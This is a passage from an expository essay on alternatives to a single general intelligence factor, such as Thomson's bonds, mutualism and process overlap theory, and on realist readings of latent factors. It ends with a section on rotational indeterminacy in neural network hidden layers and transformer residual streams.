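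## Causes other than a single general factor that give the same correlations

Even without a general factor, many small causes that overlap, or abilities that help each other grow, can produce correlations that fit one factor perfectly. Rotation and factor score indeterminacy both arise within the common factor model, so neither a better rotation nor perfectly determined factor scores would show whether that model or one of these alternatives explains the correlations.

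### Thomson's bonds

Thomson first showed this in 1916 with dice. In the later form of the theory, the mind contains a large number N of small independent elements, which Thomson called bonds. Thomson deliberately left open whether a bond was a habit, a piece of knowledge or something inherited. Each test draws on a random selection of bonds, and a person's score is the sum of those bonds' values. Thomson called a test "richer" if it used a larger share, p, of all the bonds.

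Suppose each bond has a variance of 1. Test 1 uses p₁N bonds, so its variance is p₁N. If the tests select their bonds independently, tests 1 and 2 share p₁p₂N bonds on average, and this is also the covariance of their scores. Their correlation is therefore

r₁₂ = p₁p₂N/√(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂).

The tetrad differences are zero because each of the three products of correlations equals √(p₁p₂p₃p₄). Shares of .64, .36, .25 and .16 give the correlations of the four-test example. With 100 bonds, tests 1 and 2 use 64 and 36 bonds and share about 23 on average, so their correlation is about 23/√(64 × 36) = .48.

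The overlap in any one selection of bonds can differ from its average. With 100 bonds, the correlation between tests 1 and 2 would typically differ from .48 by about .05, and with 10,000 bonds by about .005. The sampling error of this correlation is about .06 in a sample of 145 people, so even with 100 bonds the correlations would be hard to tell from a perfect one-factor pattern.

In Thomson's model, the total of all N bonds, rescaled to variance 1, meets the requirements for a factor. It correlates p₁N/√(p₁N × N) = √p₁ = .8 with test 1, and .6, .5 and .4 with the others. If the overlaps equal their averages, what remains of the scores after removing the total is also uncorrelated across tests. But the total does not cause the scores. Strengthening a single bond raises the total but improves only the tests that use that bond.

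### Whether the bonds are g in pieces

Tredoux argues that Thomson's theory restates Spearman's in different terms. A test's loading is the square root of the share of bonds it draws on, so assuming the shares amounts to assuming the loadings. Any bond can contribute to any test, which makes the bonds a general ability divided into small parts. Tredoux also rejects Thomson's claim that "the laws of probability alone" make tetrad differences vanish, because the tests must also draw on a common pool. If tests 1 and 2 used one pool of bonds and tests 3 and 4 used another, the correlations between the two pairs would be zero.

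The algebra supports Tredoux, since the total of the bonds is a version of the factor. But the two theories still differ on what happens when a single bond changes, and on whether there is one thing to look for in the brain or thousands. Tredoux fairly complains that nothing in the bond theory explains why classics should be richer than pitch discrimination, but Spearman's theory does not explain the loadings either.

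Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck raised more empirical objections, which van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues summarise in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. Some very narrow tests have high g loadings, although one would expect them to use few bonds. Visual and memory scanning tasks correlate highly despite seeming unrelated, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares others, whereas losing randomly chosen bonds should impair every ability. A defender of the model could reply that some tests draw mainly on one region of the brain. Tests that share a region would then correlate more highly than √(p₁p₂), so the model would need group factors as well.

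In *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009), Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn defended an updated version of the bonds model, partly in response to van der Maas and colleagues. They argued that it was as viable as Spearman's model, both statistically and biologically. In *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), Bartholomew, Deary and Michael Allerhand showed how to fit the bonds model and estimate a person's capacity from test scores. They concluded that the bonds model and Spearman's model are statistically indistinguishable but imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

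A notebook page, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), suggests looking at people's expected scores instead of correlations. With one factor and four tests, expected scores lie on a line in four-dimensional space, but with more bonds than tests they can lie anywhere in that space. This difference would distinguish the two models if the remainders in the factor model were pure measurement error. If the remainders also include stable abilities specific to each test, as Anderson and Rubin allow, expected scores can lie anywhere under both models.

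### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in 2006. They borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where species in a lake may all thrive because each benefits the others, without a general factor of lake quality. Similarly, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient.

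Ability i, written xᵢ, grows according to

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ.

The first term is ordinary logistic growth, which is fast at first and levels off at a limit Kᵢ. The second adds the help from other abilities, where Mᵢⱼ is the strength of ability j's effect on ability i. People differ in their growth rates a, their limits K and their starting values, while M is the same for everyone. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ for every ability, or in matrix form

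x = (I − M)⁻¹K.

Adult abilities therefore depend on K and M but not on growth rates or starting values. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities under three sets of assumptions:

| Limits K | Effects M | Correlations between adult abilities | Factors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | About 0 | 0 |
| Correlated .5 | 0 | About .5 | 1 |
| Independent | .05 | About .5 | 1 |

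Factor analysis gives almost the same result for the second simulation, which has a common source of individual differences, as for the third, which has none. In the third, one person may do well because of high limits for memory and another because of high limits for language, and the advantage spreads to their other abilities because abilities improve one another.

Unlike Thomson's model, this simulation contains no weighted sum of causes that could serve as the factor. The 16 limits and the 16 adult scores determine each other, so any weighted sum of limits is also a weighted sum of scores, and no weighted sum of scores can satisfy the factor model.

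Mutualism can reproduce the four-test example exactly as well. One solution uses independent limits with standard deviations of .86, .89, .92 and .95, and these effects:

| | From ability 1 | From ability 2 | From ability 3 | From ability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On ability 1 | – | .185 | .132 | .094 |
| On ability 2 | .253 | – | .076 | .054 |
| On ability 3 | .202 | .085 | – | .043 |
| On ability 4 | .158 | .067 | .047 | – |

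The ability with the highest loading here has the largest effects on the others, but a high loading doesn't always indicate large effects. In another simulation, van der Maas and colleagues compared an ability that strongly influences all the others with one that the others strongly influence. Each had the highest g loading in its own set of abilities.

Mutualism can also produce several levels of factors. When van der Maas and colleagues set the effects to .08 within four groups of abilities and .02 between groups, a model with four correlated group factors and a general factor above them fitted the simulated scores. Some other arrangements produce correlations that a single factor cannot. If four abilities form a circle and each raises only its two neighbours, with effects of .2 and equally variable limits, neighbours correlate .43 and opposite abilities .24. All the correlations are positive,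 but the tetrad products are .18, .18 and .06, and a single factor would require them to be equal.

Van der Maas and colleagues report that the positive correlations survive when individual effects vary around .05 and a few are negative. However, the size of the correlations is very sensitive to the average effect. For 16 abilities with an average limit of 3, the formula for adult abilities gives:

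| Effect of each ability on each other | Average adult level | Correlation between abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| .04 | 7.5 | .26 |
| .05 | 12 | .51 |
| .06 | 30 | .87 |
| .065 | 120 | .99 |

If the effects of abilities on one another exceed 1/15, or about .067, abilities grow without limit. Van der Maas and colleagues consider a short period of rising correlations in childhood, followed by a stable g, the safest reading of mixed evidence. They obtain this pattern by raising the effects to .065, just below the limit. But adult abilities would then correlate .99, far more than real tests do. The basic model has not yet produced both realistic development and realistic correlations with the same settings.

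### Process overlap theory

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. It keeps Thomson's idea of overlap but replaces his unspecified bonds with psychological processes. Some processes are specific to a domain, such as verbal or spatial ability. Tests in many domains also use processes of executive attention, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions.

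Overlap among tests can produce a general factor even when no process enters every test. Suppose there are four tests, and each pair shares one process that the other two tests don't use. If these six processes are independent and each accounts for 30% of the variance in both of its tests, all the tests correlate .30. A single factor with loadings of about .55 reproduces these correlations perfectly, although no process affects more than two tests. Kovacs and Conway, in *What Is IQ?*, accordingly treat IQ as a result of the abilities that tests measure, not as their common cause.

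Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, give the probability that a person answers an item correctly as

P = ∏ₗ 1/(1 + exp[−Σₘ aₗ(Θₗₘ − bₗ)]).

Θₗₘ is the person's level on process m in domain l, bₗ is the item's difficulty in that domain, and aₗ is how sharply the item separates people. Levels are added within a domain, so one spatial process can make up for another. But the domains' probabilities are multiplied, so strength in one domain can't fully make up for weakness in another. If the sums for executive attention and spatial ability are both 0, the probability of a correct answer is .5 × .5 = 25%. If the sums are −2 and 2, the probability falls to .12 × .88 = 10%.

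Conway and colleagues simulated 1,000 people taking nine ability tests of 100 items each. Every simulated person had 200 independent processes, with 50 each for verbal ability, spatial ability, fluid reasoning and executive attention. On average, a verbal or spatial item used 14 processes from its own domain and six executive ones, and a reasoning item used six fluid reasoning processes and 14 executive ones. Across 200 runs, a model with three group factors and g above them fitted the simulated scores well. Three separate measures of executive processes each predicted about 16% of the variance in g.

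Each item in the simulation used only a few of the 50 executive processes, but a whole test drew on nearly all of them. In a verbal test, each executive process entered about 12 of the 100 items. If we treat the scores as simple sums, the executive parts of a verbal and a spatial test would correlate about .93. Conway and colleagues present the result as a general factor without a general ability, but Tredoux's criticism of Thomson applies here too, because the total of the executive processes works much like a general ability. The simulation does show that such an ability can consist of many independent parts.

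The theory predicts that each executive process explains something different about g. Conway and colleagues tested this on three existing datasets of 243, 234 and 945 people, the last two of which probably overlap. The results do not support the prediction. Updating the contents of working memory predicted g, with coefficients of .53, .68 and .68, but inhibiting responses and shifting between tasks did not, and the model fitted well only in the first dataset. Conway and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that the tasks measured several processes at once.

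Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*, found a similar problem when they reanalysed data from 228 adults. The adults had taken 18 intelligence subtests and three reaction-time tasks, which measured selective attention, sustained attention and speed of decision making. The variance shared by the three tasks explained about a quarter of the variance in g, and no single task explained any beyond that. Controlling for the tasks hardly changed the partial correlations between reasoning, speed and memory. Troche and colleagues consider it premature to reject the theory, because all three measures were reaction times and other executive processes might give different results.

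### Training, genes and the brain

Training experiments could show what changes together, which correlations cannot. Suppose training raises the score on test 4 by one standard deviation. For the versions of the models that reproduce the four-test example, the other tests should gain the following amounts:

| What the training improves | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common cause | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
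| Only what is specific to test 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All the bonds that test 4 uses | .32 | .24 | .20 |
| The growth limit of ability 4 | .12 | .09 | .08 |

The gains are in the ratio 8:6:5 in every row except the second. A researcher who found gains of .32, .24 and .20 could therefore explain them by bonds, or by training that slightly raised a common cause and mostly improved something specific to test 4. A lasting gain with no transfer would count against the last two rows, unless people had only learned tricks for one test. Van der Maas and colleagues expect training in working memory or processing speed to have little effect on general intelligence, even though both correlate highly with g. A lack of transfer would therefore be consistent with both mutualism and a common cause that training cannot affect.

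Genetic findings are similarly ambiguous. According to van der Maas and colleagues, twin studies attribute 50% to 80% of the variance in cognitive tests and g to genes, but no single gene correlates strongly with either. In the mutualism model, many independent genes could influence the separate growth limits, and the abilities' effects on each other would make g heritable. Genetic influence would also increase with age, because the limits have little effect at first. But many genes could also influence a single common cause.

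Mutualism less easily explains why tests with higher g loadings tend to be more heritable. Van der Maas and colleagues can reproduce this pattern only by adding correlations of about .01 to .09 between the genetic influences on different abilities. They acknowledge that correlated parameters undermine the idea of the model, since such correlations bring back a common influence, though a very weak one.

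Van der Maas and colleagues say that the best way to refute mutualism would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with g. Brain size falls far short of this, with a correlation of about .4 with intelligence among adults. Tredoux cites that correlation against Thomson, whose model seems to imply that ability grows in proportion to the number of bonds, but the correlation is equally weak support for a single cause. If brain size correlated .4 with the factor in the four-test example and affected the tests only through that factor, holding brain size constant would reduce the covariance between tests 1 and 2 only from .48 to .40.

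### Evidence from development

Mutualism's most distinctive prediction is that being good at one thing should speed up children's and adolescents' growth in another. Correlations between infant and adult scores are less useful for testing mutualism. Performance in the first three years hardly predicts performance at 18, as mutualism implies, but van der Maas and colleagues also found that predictability rose with age when they simulated a common source.

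Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 on vocabulary and matrix reasoning, in which people complete visual patterns. They tested 566 of them again about a year and a half later. Kievit and colleagues compared three models: a common factor at each time, reasoning that helps vocabulary grow but not the reverse, and effects in both directions. The third was mutualism, and it fitted best:

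| Model | χ² | Degrees of freedom | RMSEA (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common factor | 30.08 | 3 | .107 |
| Reasoning helps vocabulary | 26.28 | 3 | .099 |
| Each helps the other | .13 | 2 | .000 |

People with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more in vocabulary, after controlling for their starting score on the ability that was improving. That control can itself create the effect. Suppose nobody's reasoning changes, 20% of the variance in reasoning scores is random error, and vocabulary correlates .5 with the first reasoning score. Among people with the same first score, those with better vocabularies tend to be better reasoners whose scores were lowered by error, so their scores tend to rise the next time. A regression would give an extra gain of .2 × .5/(1 − .5²) = .13 standard deviations in reasoning for each standard deviation of vocabulary.

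*Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* demonstrates this problem in simulations of the type of model that Kievit and colleagues used. Higher reliability or several measures of each ability might not remove it. The false effect disappeared when the simulations treated the relation between starting score and change as a covariance instead of a regression. A reanalysis of the data from Kievit and colleagues, with the starting score as a covariate, again gave positive effects in both directions. Real mutualism and regression to the mean would both produce that result, so the good fit in 2017 is much weaker evidence for mutualism than it looks.

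Studies that measure people more than twice can separate stable differences between people from changes within a person. *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement* notes that many studies of mutual effects measure people only twice, or use small or selective samples. Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and concluded that associative learning and fluid intelligence help each other develop. A comment published the same year, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, used simulated reanalyses to dispute that conclusion.

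Another study from 2026, *Beyond Structure and Change*, concludes that g describes well how children differ in the abilities they have reached, but does not by itself organise how each child changes. This counts against a theory in which growth in a single ability drives growth in all the others. The study also found that interactions between processes changed as children developed, and that change did not always occur through attention and executive control. It therefore proposes a version of mutualism whose effects differ between people and ages, and a version of process overlap theory in which the overlap changes as children develop. Both versions would have more free parameters than the originals, so researchers would need to measure the same children many times to test them.

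## Realist and instrumentalist readings of latent factors

Psychologists can agree on a factor's loadings, and on how well the tests determine it, and still disagree about whether it exists. A realist holds that a factor stands for something that causes the test scores and exists whether or not anyone measures it. An instrumentalist uses the factor to summarise scores or predict other variables, without claiming that any such thing exists.

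Spearman and Jensen were realists about g. Spearman came to liken it to mental energy, and Jensen looked for its basis in the brain. Realists need not think that g is simple. According to Carroll's (1995) commentary on *The Mismeasure of Man*, Jensen and John Kranzler suggested in 1991 that g is a composite of several traits.

Burt treated factors more like coordinates, which describe where something is without affecting it. A 1941 review of his book *The Factors of the Mind* reports its thesis that factors are not psychological entities, but result from the investigator's principles of classification and method of analysis. Tredoux notes that Thomson explicitly doubted that g was more than a mathematical artefact. But Thomson's theory included real bonds, so he was a realist about what lay behind g.

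Constructivists go further than Burt and regard every factor as a construction of the human mind. The strictest of them, operationalists, hold that there is nothing beyond the weighted sum of the test scores. The disagreement continues in Replication Index's *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (2024), which complains that the psychologist William Revelle had compared latent variables to the Easter bunny the year before, and says psychologists have "latent variable phobia".

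### Why measurement seems to require realism

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that the factor model makes sense as a model of measurement only if the factor is real. They start by noting that psychologists use "factor" to mean both a symbol in the equations and a score computed from the tests. The symbol by itself has no connection to the world, so anyone who calls the score an estimate needs to explain what it estimates.

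Operationalists, who hold that a factor is nothing but a score on particular items, cannot say that different sets of items measure the same ability. Suppose a test has three items, a, b and c. On the operationalist view, a and b together measure one thing, b and c measure another, and it makes no sense to ask whether all three items measure the same ability. Adaptive tests, which give people different questions and place everyone on one scale, would make no sense either.

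Instrumentalists have trouble explaining their choice of weights. If the score is only a summary, it is unclear why test 1 in the four-test example should get a weight of .575 and test 4 a weight of .123. These weights best predict the factor, but that aim is hard to justify for someone who doubts that the factor exists. An instrumentalist could reasonably choose the weights that best predict job performance instead, but that would be ordinary regression rather than factor analysis.

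In a reflective model, the latent variable affects the observed ones. For example, dominance tends to make people agree that they would be good military leaders. In a formative model, the observed variables determine the latent one. Socioeconomic status, for example, is a summary of income, education and neighbourhood, so a raise in salary increases it. The common factor model is reflective, and Borsboom and colleagues think that only realism gives a reason to prefer it to a formative one. Principal components are formative. Borsboom (2006) points out that if the Big Five personality traits were principal components, they could not cause anyone's test scores, because the scores would determine them.

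Their last main argument is about error. A psychologist who concludes that John is more intelligent than Jane because his factor score is higher might be mistaken, and the model gives the probability of such a mistake. But there can be a mistake only if there is a correct answer, so John and Jane must have true positions on the factor. Bayesians need true positions too, since a 95% interval for John's factor score is a range of plausible values for his true position.

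This argument establishes less than the others. An estimate of John's average over all the tests in a behaviour domain can also be wrong, and that average need not cause anything. So the possibility of error requires a fact about John, but not a common cause of his scores. Only the reflective direction of the model, in which the factor causes the scores, requires a common cause.

Borsboom and colleagues also insist that none of this proves any particular factor exists. Realism is part of the model's assumptions, and a good fit does not confirm them. They cite a demonstration in which people tossed coins and the researcher scored the results as answers to test items. The data perfectly fitted the Rasch model, a standard item response model, although no ability was involved.

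Fit does not even show whether people differ along continuous dimensions or fall into types. A model with p types of people can imply the same correlations as one with p − 1 continuous factors, so the correlations behind the Big Five could equally come from six types of personality. In the four-test example, there might be only two equally common types of people. If one type averages .8, .6, .5 and .4 on the tests, the other averages −.8, −.6, −.5 and −.4, and scores are uncorrelated within each type, then tests 1 and 2 correlate .8 × .6 = .48, and the other correlations match as well. The correlations cannot reveal the types, though the full distribution might, because the scores on test 1 would have two peaks.

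A constructivist can ask only that a model fit the data, not that it be true. Borsboom and colleagues reply that models which fit equally well would then be interchangeable. For the six verbal and spatial tests, the model with two abilities that correlate .724 fits exactly as well as the model with a general factor and a contrast factor that are uncorrelated. If "true" meant only "fits", an analyst could estimate the correlation of .724 while assuming a model in which the factors are uncorrelated. Burt probably would not have objected, because he saw the two models as descriptions of the same scores. But someone who takes that view should not also say that verbal ability causes people to do well on verbal tests.

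### Differences between people and processes within one person

Borsboom and colleagues argue that a factor model of many people tested once cannot show what a factor does within one person, even if the factor is real. In the model, each person's factor score is constant, so it cannot explain anything that varies within that person. For example, the model cannot support the claim that Einstein needed extraordinary intelligence to come up with E = mc², if this means that intelligence did something inside his head. It does support the claim that a person with a lower factor score would probably have done worse than Einstein, because that claim compares two people.

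Suppose 70% of people at a given level of intelligence answer a certain item correctly. Each of them may have a 70% chance of getting it right, or 70% of them may always get it right while the others never do. A single testing session gives the same data in both cases.

Correlations between people can have the opposite sign from correlations within a person. Suppose that 80% of the variance in each of two tests comes from stable differences between people, and the rest from daily fluctuations. The stable components of the two tests correlate .6, but the daily components correlate −.5 because effort spent on one test leaves less for the other. Testing many people once would then give a correlation of .8 × .6 − .2 × .5 = .38, while testing one person on many days would give −.5.

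Borsboom and colleagues report simulations by Peter Molenaar and others in which the number of factors varied between individuals. A model with one or two factors still fitted the data from a single time point very well, even when most individuals had a different structure. In real personality data, the structure within individuals has also differed substantially from the five factors found between people.

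To show how little g has to do with any particular answer, they imagine Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He looks at the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. In this account he uses perception, memory and insight, but general intelligence plays no part in any step. John and his equally intelligent nephew might both fail an item for different reasons, one because he forgets the pattern and the other because he cannot picture a rotation.

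Some psychological variables may have the same structure within people as between them. Arousal could be an example, if one person varies from day to day in the same way that people differ from one another. Other variables may have a different structure in each person, and a very stable trait may hardly vary within anyone. Borsboom and colleagues call it "slightly embarrassing" that psychologists cannot say which of these descriptions fits intelligence.

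The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that if a latent variable is a cause, it must be a cause within individuals. Borsboom (2017), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, grants that Weinberger clearly spells out the strong assumptions behind latent variable models. The objection is hard to avoid, because test scores come from individuals answering questions. If nothing in any of them corresponds to g, differences in g can only summarise differences in other things. The 2003 paper comes close to accepting this when it suggests that such a factor may be an emergent property of a population, which individual processes produce but no individual has. This realism is much weaker than Spearman's, and it is compatible with both the bonds model and mutualism.

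### Gould's charge of reification

Reification is the mistake of treating an abstraction as a thing. *Latent variables* (Borsboom, 2009) opens with a warning by the behaviourist B. F. Skinner that trouble begins once we turn the adjective "able" into the noun "ability". Reification is also one of Gould's main charges in *The Mismeasure of Man*, which accuses Spearman and Burt of turning a vague social concept into a thing with a place in the brain, a definite heritability and a single number for each person. The biologist Richard Lewontin went further in a review of the book, tracing the error to the "atomistic system of Cartesian explanation" (quoted in Davis, 1983). Davis, a critic of Gould, calls this view pessimistic metaphysics.

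Besides the argument from rotation, Gould pointed out that g is consistent with two opposite causal explanations. People might do well on most tests because they were born cleverer, or because they had better schools, enough food, and books at home.

Carroll replies that factor analysts do not regard factors as physical things, or are wrong if they do. He describes factors as "sources of variance" or dimensions that help to explain what people do, as mass and force help to explain physical events. The claim that a factor is a cause is only a hypothesis, which later research has to confirm or reject. Heredity and environment can both contribute to g, and factor analysis was never supposed to separate them. Carroll adds that IQ tests would exist even if nobody had invented factor analysis.

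Carroll is right that proposing a cause and then testing it is not a fallacy. Gould's two stories also don't count against realism, because a real property can have several causes, as height depends on both genes and nutrition. But Carroll claims more than he seems to when he compares g with mass. Physicists can measure mass in several independent ways and change it predictably, whereas Carroll leaves that kind of evidence for g to later research. If g is only a dimension, it describes the correlations without explaining them, and anyone who claims that it does explain them needs that evidence.

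Gould's charge is fair against anyone who treats a good fit as proof that g exists. Carroll comes close to this when he writes that if a general factor turns up in data, "there is reason to believe that such a factor exists in the data". This is true if "factor" means a pattern in the correlations, but that pattern may not correspond to a property of people. Carroll also warns that the nature of g depends on the test battery, so highly verbal tests give a g biased towards verbal ability. A realist therefore has to explain which battery's g is the real one.

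### Prediction and explanation

Johnson uses factor analysis to make precise a general problem in the philosophy of science, the underdetermination of theory by evidence. Evidence underdetermines a theory if a rival theory accounts for the same evidence equally well. W. V. Quine, the philosopher most associated with the idea, described such rivals as sharing their observable consequences and differing only in some extra "stuffing". Two versions of a factor fit this description exactly, because they share the predictable part f̂ and differ only in the stuffing, u.

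The factor model requires this stuffing because it follows a principle that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated in general form. If two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and the correlation disappears among cases that share the same value of that cause. In the factor model, test scores are uncorrelated among people with the same factor scores. Johnson concludes that an analyst using a linear model can satisfy Reichenbach's principle or have determinate factors, but not both. This follows from the dimension count given earlier, as long as the battery is finite and every test has some unique variance.

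This forces a choice between predicting the scores and explaining their correlations. In the four-test example, f̂ accounts for more of the variance in every test than the factor does:

| Test | Variance accounted for by the factor | Variance accounted for by f̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 86% |
| 2 | 36% | 49% |
| 3 | 25% | 34% |
| 4 | 16% | 22% |

But only the factor removes the correlations between the tests. Johnson describes the factor model as making the data somewhat less likely in exchange for an explanation. For this reason he rejects Gould's description of factor analysis as a "brutally empirical technique". A pure empiricist would keep f̂ and drop the factor, which is what researchers do when they compute factor scores and ignore indeterminacy.

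The comparison in the table somewhat favors f̂, because f̂ is computed from the scores it predicts. Predicting something new is a better test. In the earlier example, f̂ correlates .50 with job performance. Adding a coin toss to f̂, to make it a proper version of the factor, lowers the correlation to .43, so f̂ is more useful to an employer. But if a real ability causes the scores and affects performance as a structural equation model assumes, that ability correlates .58 with performance, and an employer who could measure it directly would predict performance better than with f̂. So f̂ is the best choice given only the four tests, but this is not evidence that there is nothing further to measure.

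### Norton's proposal to drop the surplus

The philosopher John Norton doubts that underdetermination is a serious problem. If two theories share a core that accounts for all the observations, he proposes treating anything else they contain as "representing nothing physical". His example is Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electromagnetism, which included an ether at rest. No observation could show which state of motion counted as rest, so physicists after Einstein concluded that the ether's state of rest was a fiction rather than an unknowable truth.

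Applied to factor analysis, the proposal is to keep f̂ and treat u as a fiction. Johnson agrees that Norton's description fits, since all versions of the factor share f̂ and test scores give no reason to prefer one u over another. But it does not follow that the model can do without u. Dropping u means denying at least one of the model's empirical claims, such as that the remainders are uncorrelated with the factor, and those claims may be true. It also removes the explanation of the correlations, whereas physicists could drop the ether's state of rest and keep every law they used to make predictions.

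Norton could weaken the proposal by treating only the question of which u is right as empty, and keeping the requirement that some u exists, along with the loadings and ρ², which are the same in every version. This would be sensible if no possible observation could answer that question, as with the ether, but observations beyond the four tests are possible. If working memory causes the scores, a separate measure of it would contain information about the right u and could rule out many of the others.

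Norton also suggests that if we can prove two theories equivalent, they are probably very similar. Factor analysis is a counterexample, because we can give a short proof that even uncorrelated versions of a factor are equivalent.

### What follows from indeterminacy

The fact that many variables satisfy the model does not show that no factor exists, though some critics draw that conclusion. Suppose four rough indicators of adult height, such as shoe size and sleeve length, have height as their only common cause and loadings of .8, .6, .5 and .4. Given these indicators, height is just as indeterminate as the ability in the four-test example. If heights have a standard deviation of 7 cm, the indicators leave an error with a standard deviation of about 3.6 cm, and other variables that correlate only .48 with one another satisfy the model equally well. Nobody would conclude from this that people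 have no height. Measuring people with a tape would show which variable was the right one, and a coin-toss version would not match the measurements.

The example does not help a realist who has only the four indicators, because the indicators would not show that the common cause was height rather than, say, weight. Realists about g have a further problem, because bonds or mutualism could produce the same correlations without any common cause.

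Johnson distinguishes four kinds of uncertainty that a realist should acknowledge:

- sampling error, for example in the loadings
- a person's unknown value of u, when the distribution of u is known
- the unknown distribution of u
- the possibility that u has different distributions in different groups, or in one group at different times, without any effect on the correlations

Researchers usually treat all the uncertainty as if it were sampling error.

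Peeters calls his view pragmatist-realist. He holds that researchers may regard a factor as real, even if no ordinary word describes it, when the factor model adequately describes how the data came about and the tests determine the factor scores well. His theorem about very large test batteries supports this view because it leaves almost no doubt about which possible set of scores represents the factor. He also warns against thinking that naming a factor explains it.

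This deals with indeterminacy but not with the alternatives to a common cause. If Thomson's theory were true, thousands of tests would determine the total of the bonds almost exactly. The model would then work in Peeters's practical sense, although the total is not a common cause. Requiring the model to describe how the data came about excludes this case, but neither a good fit nor high determinacy shows that the model meets this requirement.

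### Evidence that could support a realist claim

Researchers could first look for a candidate property that they can measure without using the tests. If it is the factor in the four-test example, it should correlate .8, .6, .5 and .4 with the tests, and the tests should be uncorrelated among people who have the same amount of it. Measurement error would weaken these correlations by a known proportion, so if repeated measurements of the candidate correlated .81, the expected values would be .9 times as large, or .72, .54, .45 and .36. Correlations of .40, .30, .25 and .20 would also have the right proportions, but they would mean that the candidate correlated only about .56 with the factor. Even a candidate that is the factor would correlate only .86 with people's estimated factor scores.

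A candidate for the factor could have the right correlations and still be a coin-toss version or the total of many bonds, so researchers would also need to change it and see what effects follow. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that physicists have good reason to believe in electrons because they can use them to produce effects in other things. Borsboom and colleagues suspect that few latent variables in psychology would meet a standard like this. Height does. In their example, Einstein puts on platform shoes and can then reach the same shelves as someone already that tall, so a change within one person has the same effect as a difference between two people.

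Raising the candidate by half a standard deviation should raise the four test scores by .40, .30, .25 and .20. The sizes of the gains must match the independently measured change in the candidate, because the earlier training example showed that the right proportions alone are not enough. If mental speed and working memory both had the right correlations, researchers could change one while holding the other constant and see which one changed the scores.

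Studies of how people solve test items would provide another kind of evidence. Borsboom and colleagues cite work by Susan Embretson, who built latent variable models from theories of cognitive processes and showed how a single latent variable can emerge from many distinct processes. If researchers could change those processes one at a time, and each affected only some of the tests, that would support reading g as a summary of many causes. If one process affected all the tests by the predicted amounts, that would support Spearman's reading in a way that correlations alone cannot.

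## What carries over to the hidden variables of neural networks

A neural network computes its outputs through layers of intermediate values, and researchers try to work out what these hidden values represent. Rotational indeterminacy arises in some layers but not others. Factor score indeterminacy mostly does not arise, because anyone who can run the network can record every hidden value.

### Rotating a hidden layer

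A two-layer linear network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden values h = W₁x, and then multiplies h by W₂ to get the output. For any matrix R that has an inverse,

W₂W₁ = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁).

The network on the right has hidden values Rh instead of h but gives the same output for every input. This is the same step as inserting T and T⁻¹ between loadings and factors. Suppose an input gives two hidden units the values 3 and 1, and the output is their sum, 4. Turning the axes by 45° gives hidden values of 2.83 and 1.41 and output weights of 1.41 and 0, so the output is still 1.41 × 2.83 = 4. Both units affect the output in the first network, but only one does in the second. We therefore cannot determine what a single hidden unit means from the network's input-output behavior alone.

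Most networks also apply a nonlinear function to each hidden value separately, which removes most of this freedom. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so it turns hidden values of 1 and −1 into 1 and 0. In the rotated network, the same input gives 0 and 1.41, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating these back gives 1 and −1. The two networks no longer compute the same thing, so the choice of axes is no longer arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that the units can still be reordered under any such function. With ReLU, one can also multiply a unit's input by a positive number and divide its output by the same number without changing what the network computes.

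Even when the axes are fixed, they may not be meaningful, because a unit can still respond to a mixture of unrelated things. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes mixed findings on whether single units represent single ideas, with a growing consensus that networks have at least some tendency to work this way. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove when this should happen in one setting. They assume that hidden causes produced the inputs, and that the network learns to predict labels whose probabilities depend on weighted sums of those causes. If the network has enough hidden units, the part of the layer that affects its predictions is a linear mixture of the causes, so the rotation is still undetermined. Each unit matches one cause if there are exactly as many units as causes, the causes are exponentially distributed within each label, activations cannot be negative,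 and training favours small activations.

Their simulations supported this. In all ten training runs per condition, the hidden layer was almost exactly a linear mixture of the causes, but individual units matched single causes only when the causes were sparse and the activations non-negative. With fewer units than causes, the best network distorts the causes nonlinearly. This shortage of units may well be usual in language models, which many researchers believe represent far more features than they have units.

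### Preferred axes in a transformer

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a main data pathway called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it through one matrix and adds its result back through another, and no nonlinear function is applied to the stream's coordinates. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic argued in 2021 that the stream's axes should therefore be arbitrary, as in the linear network.

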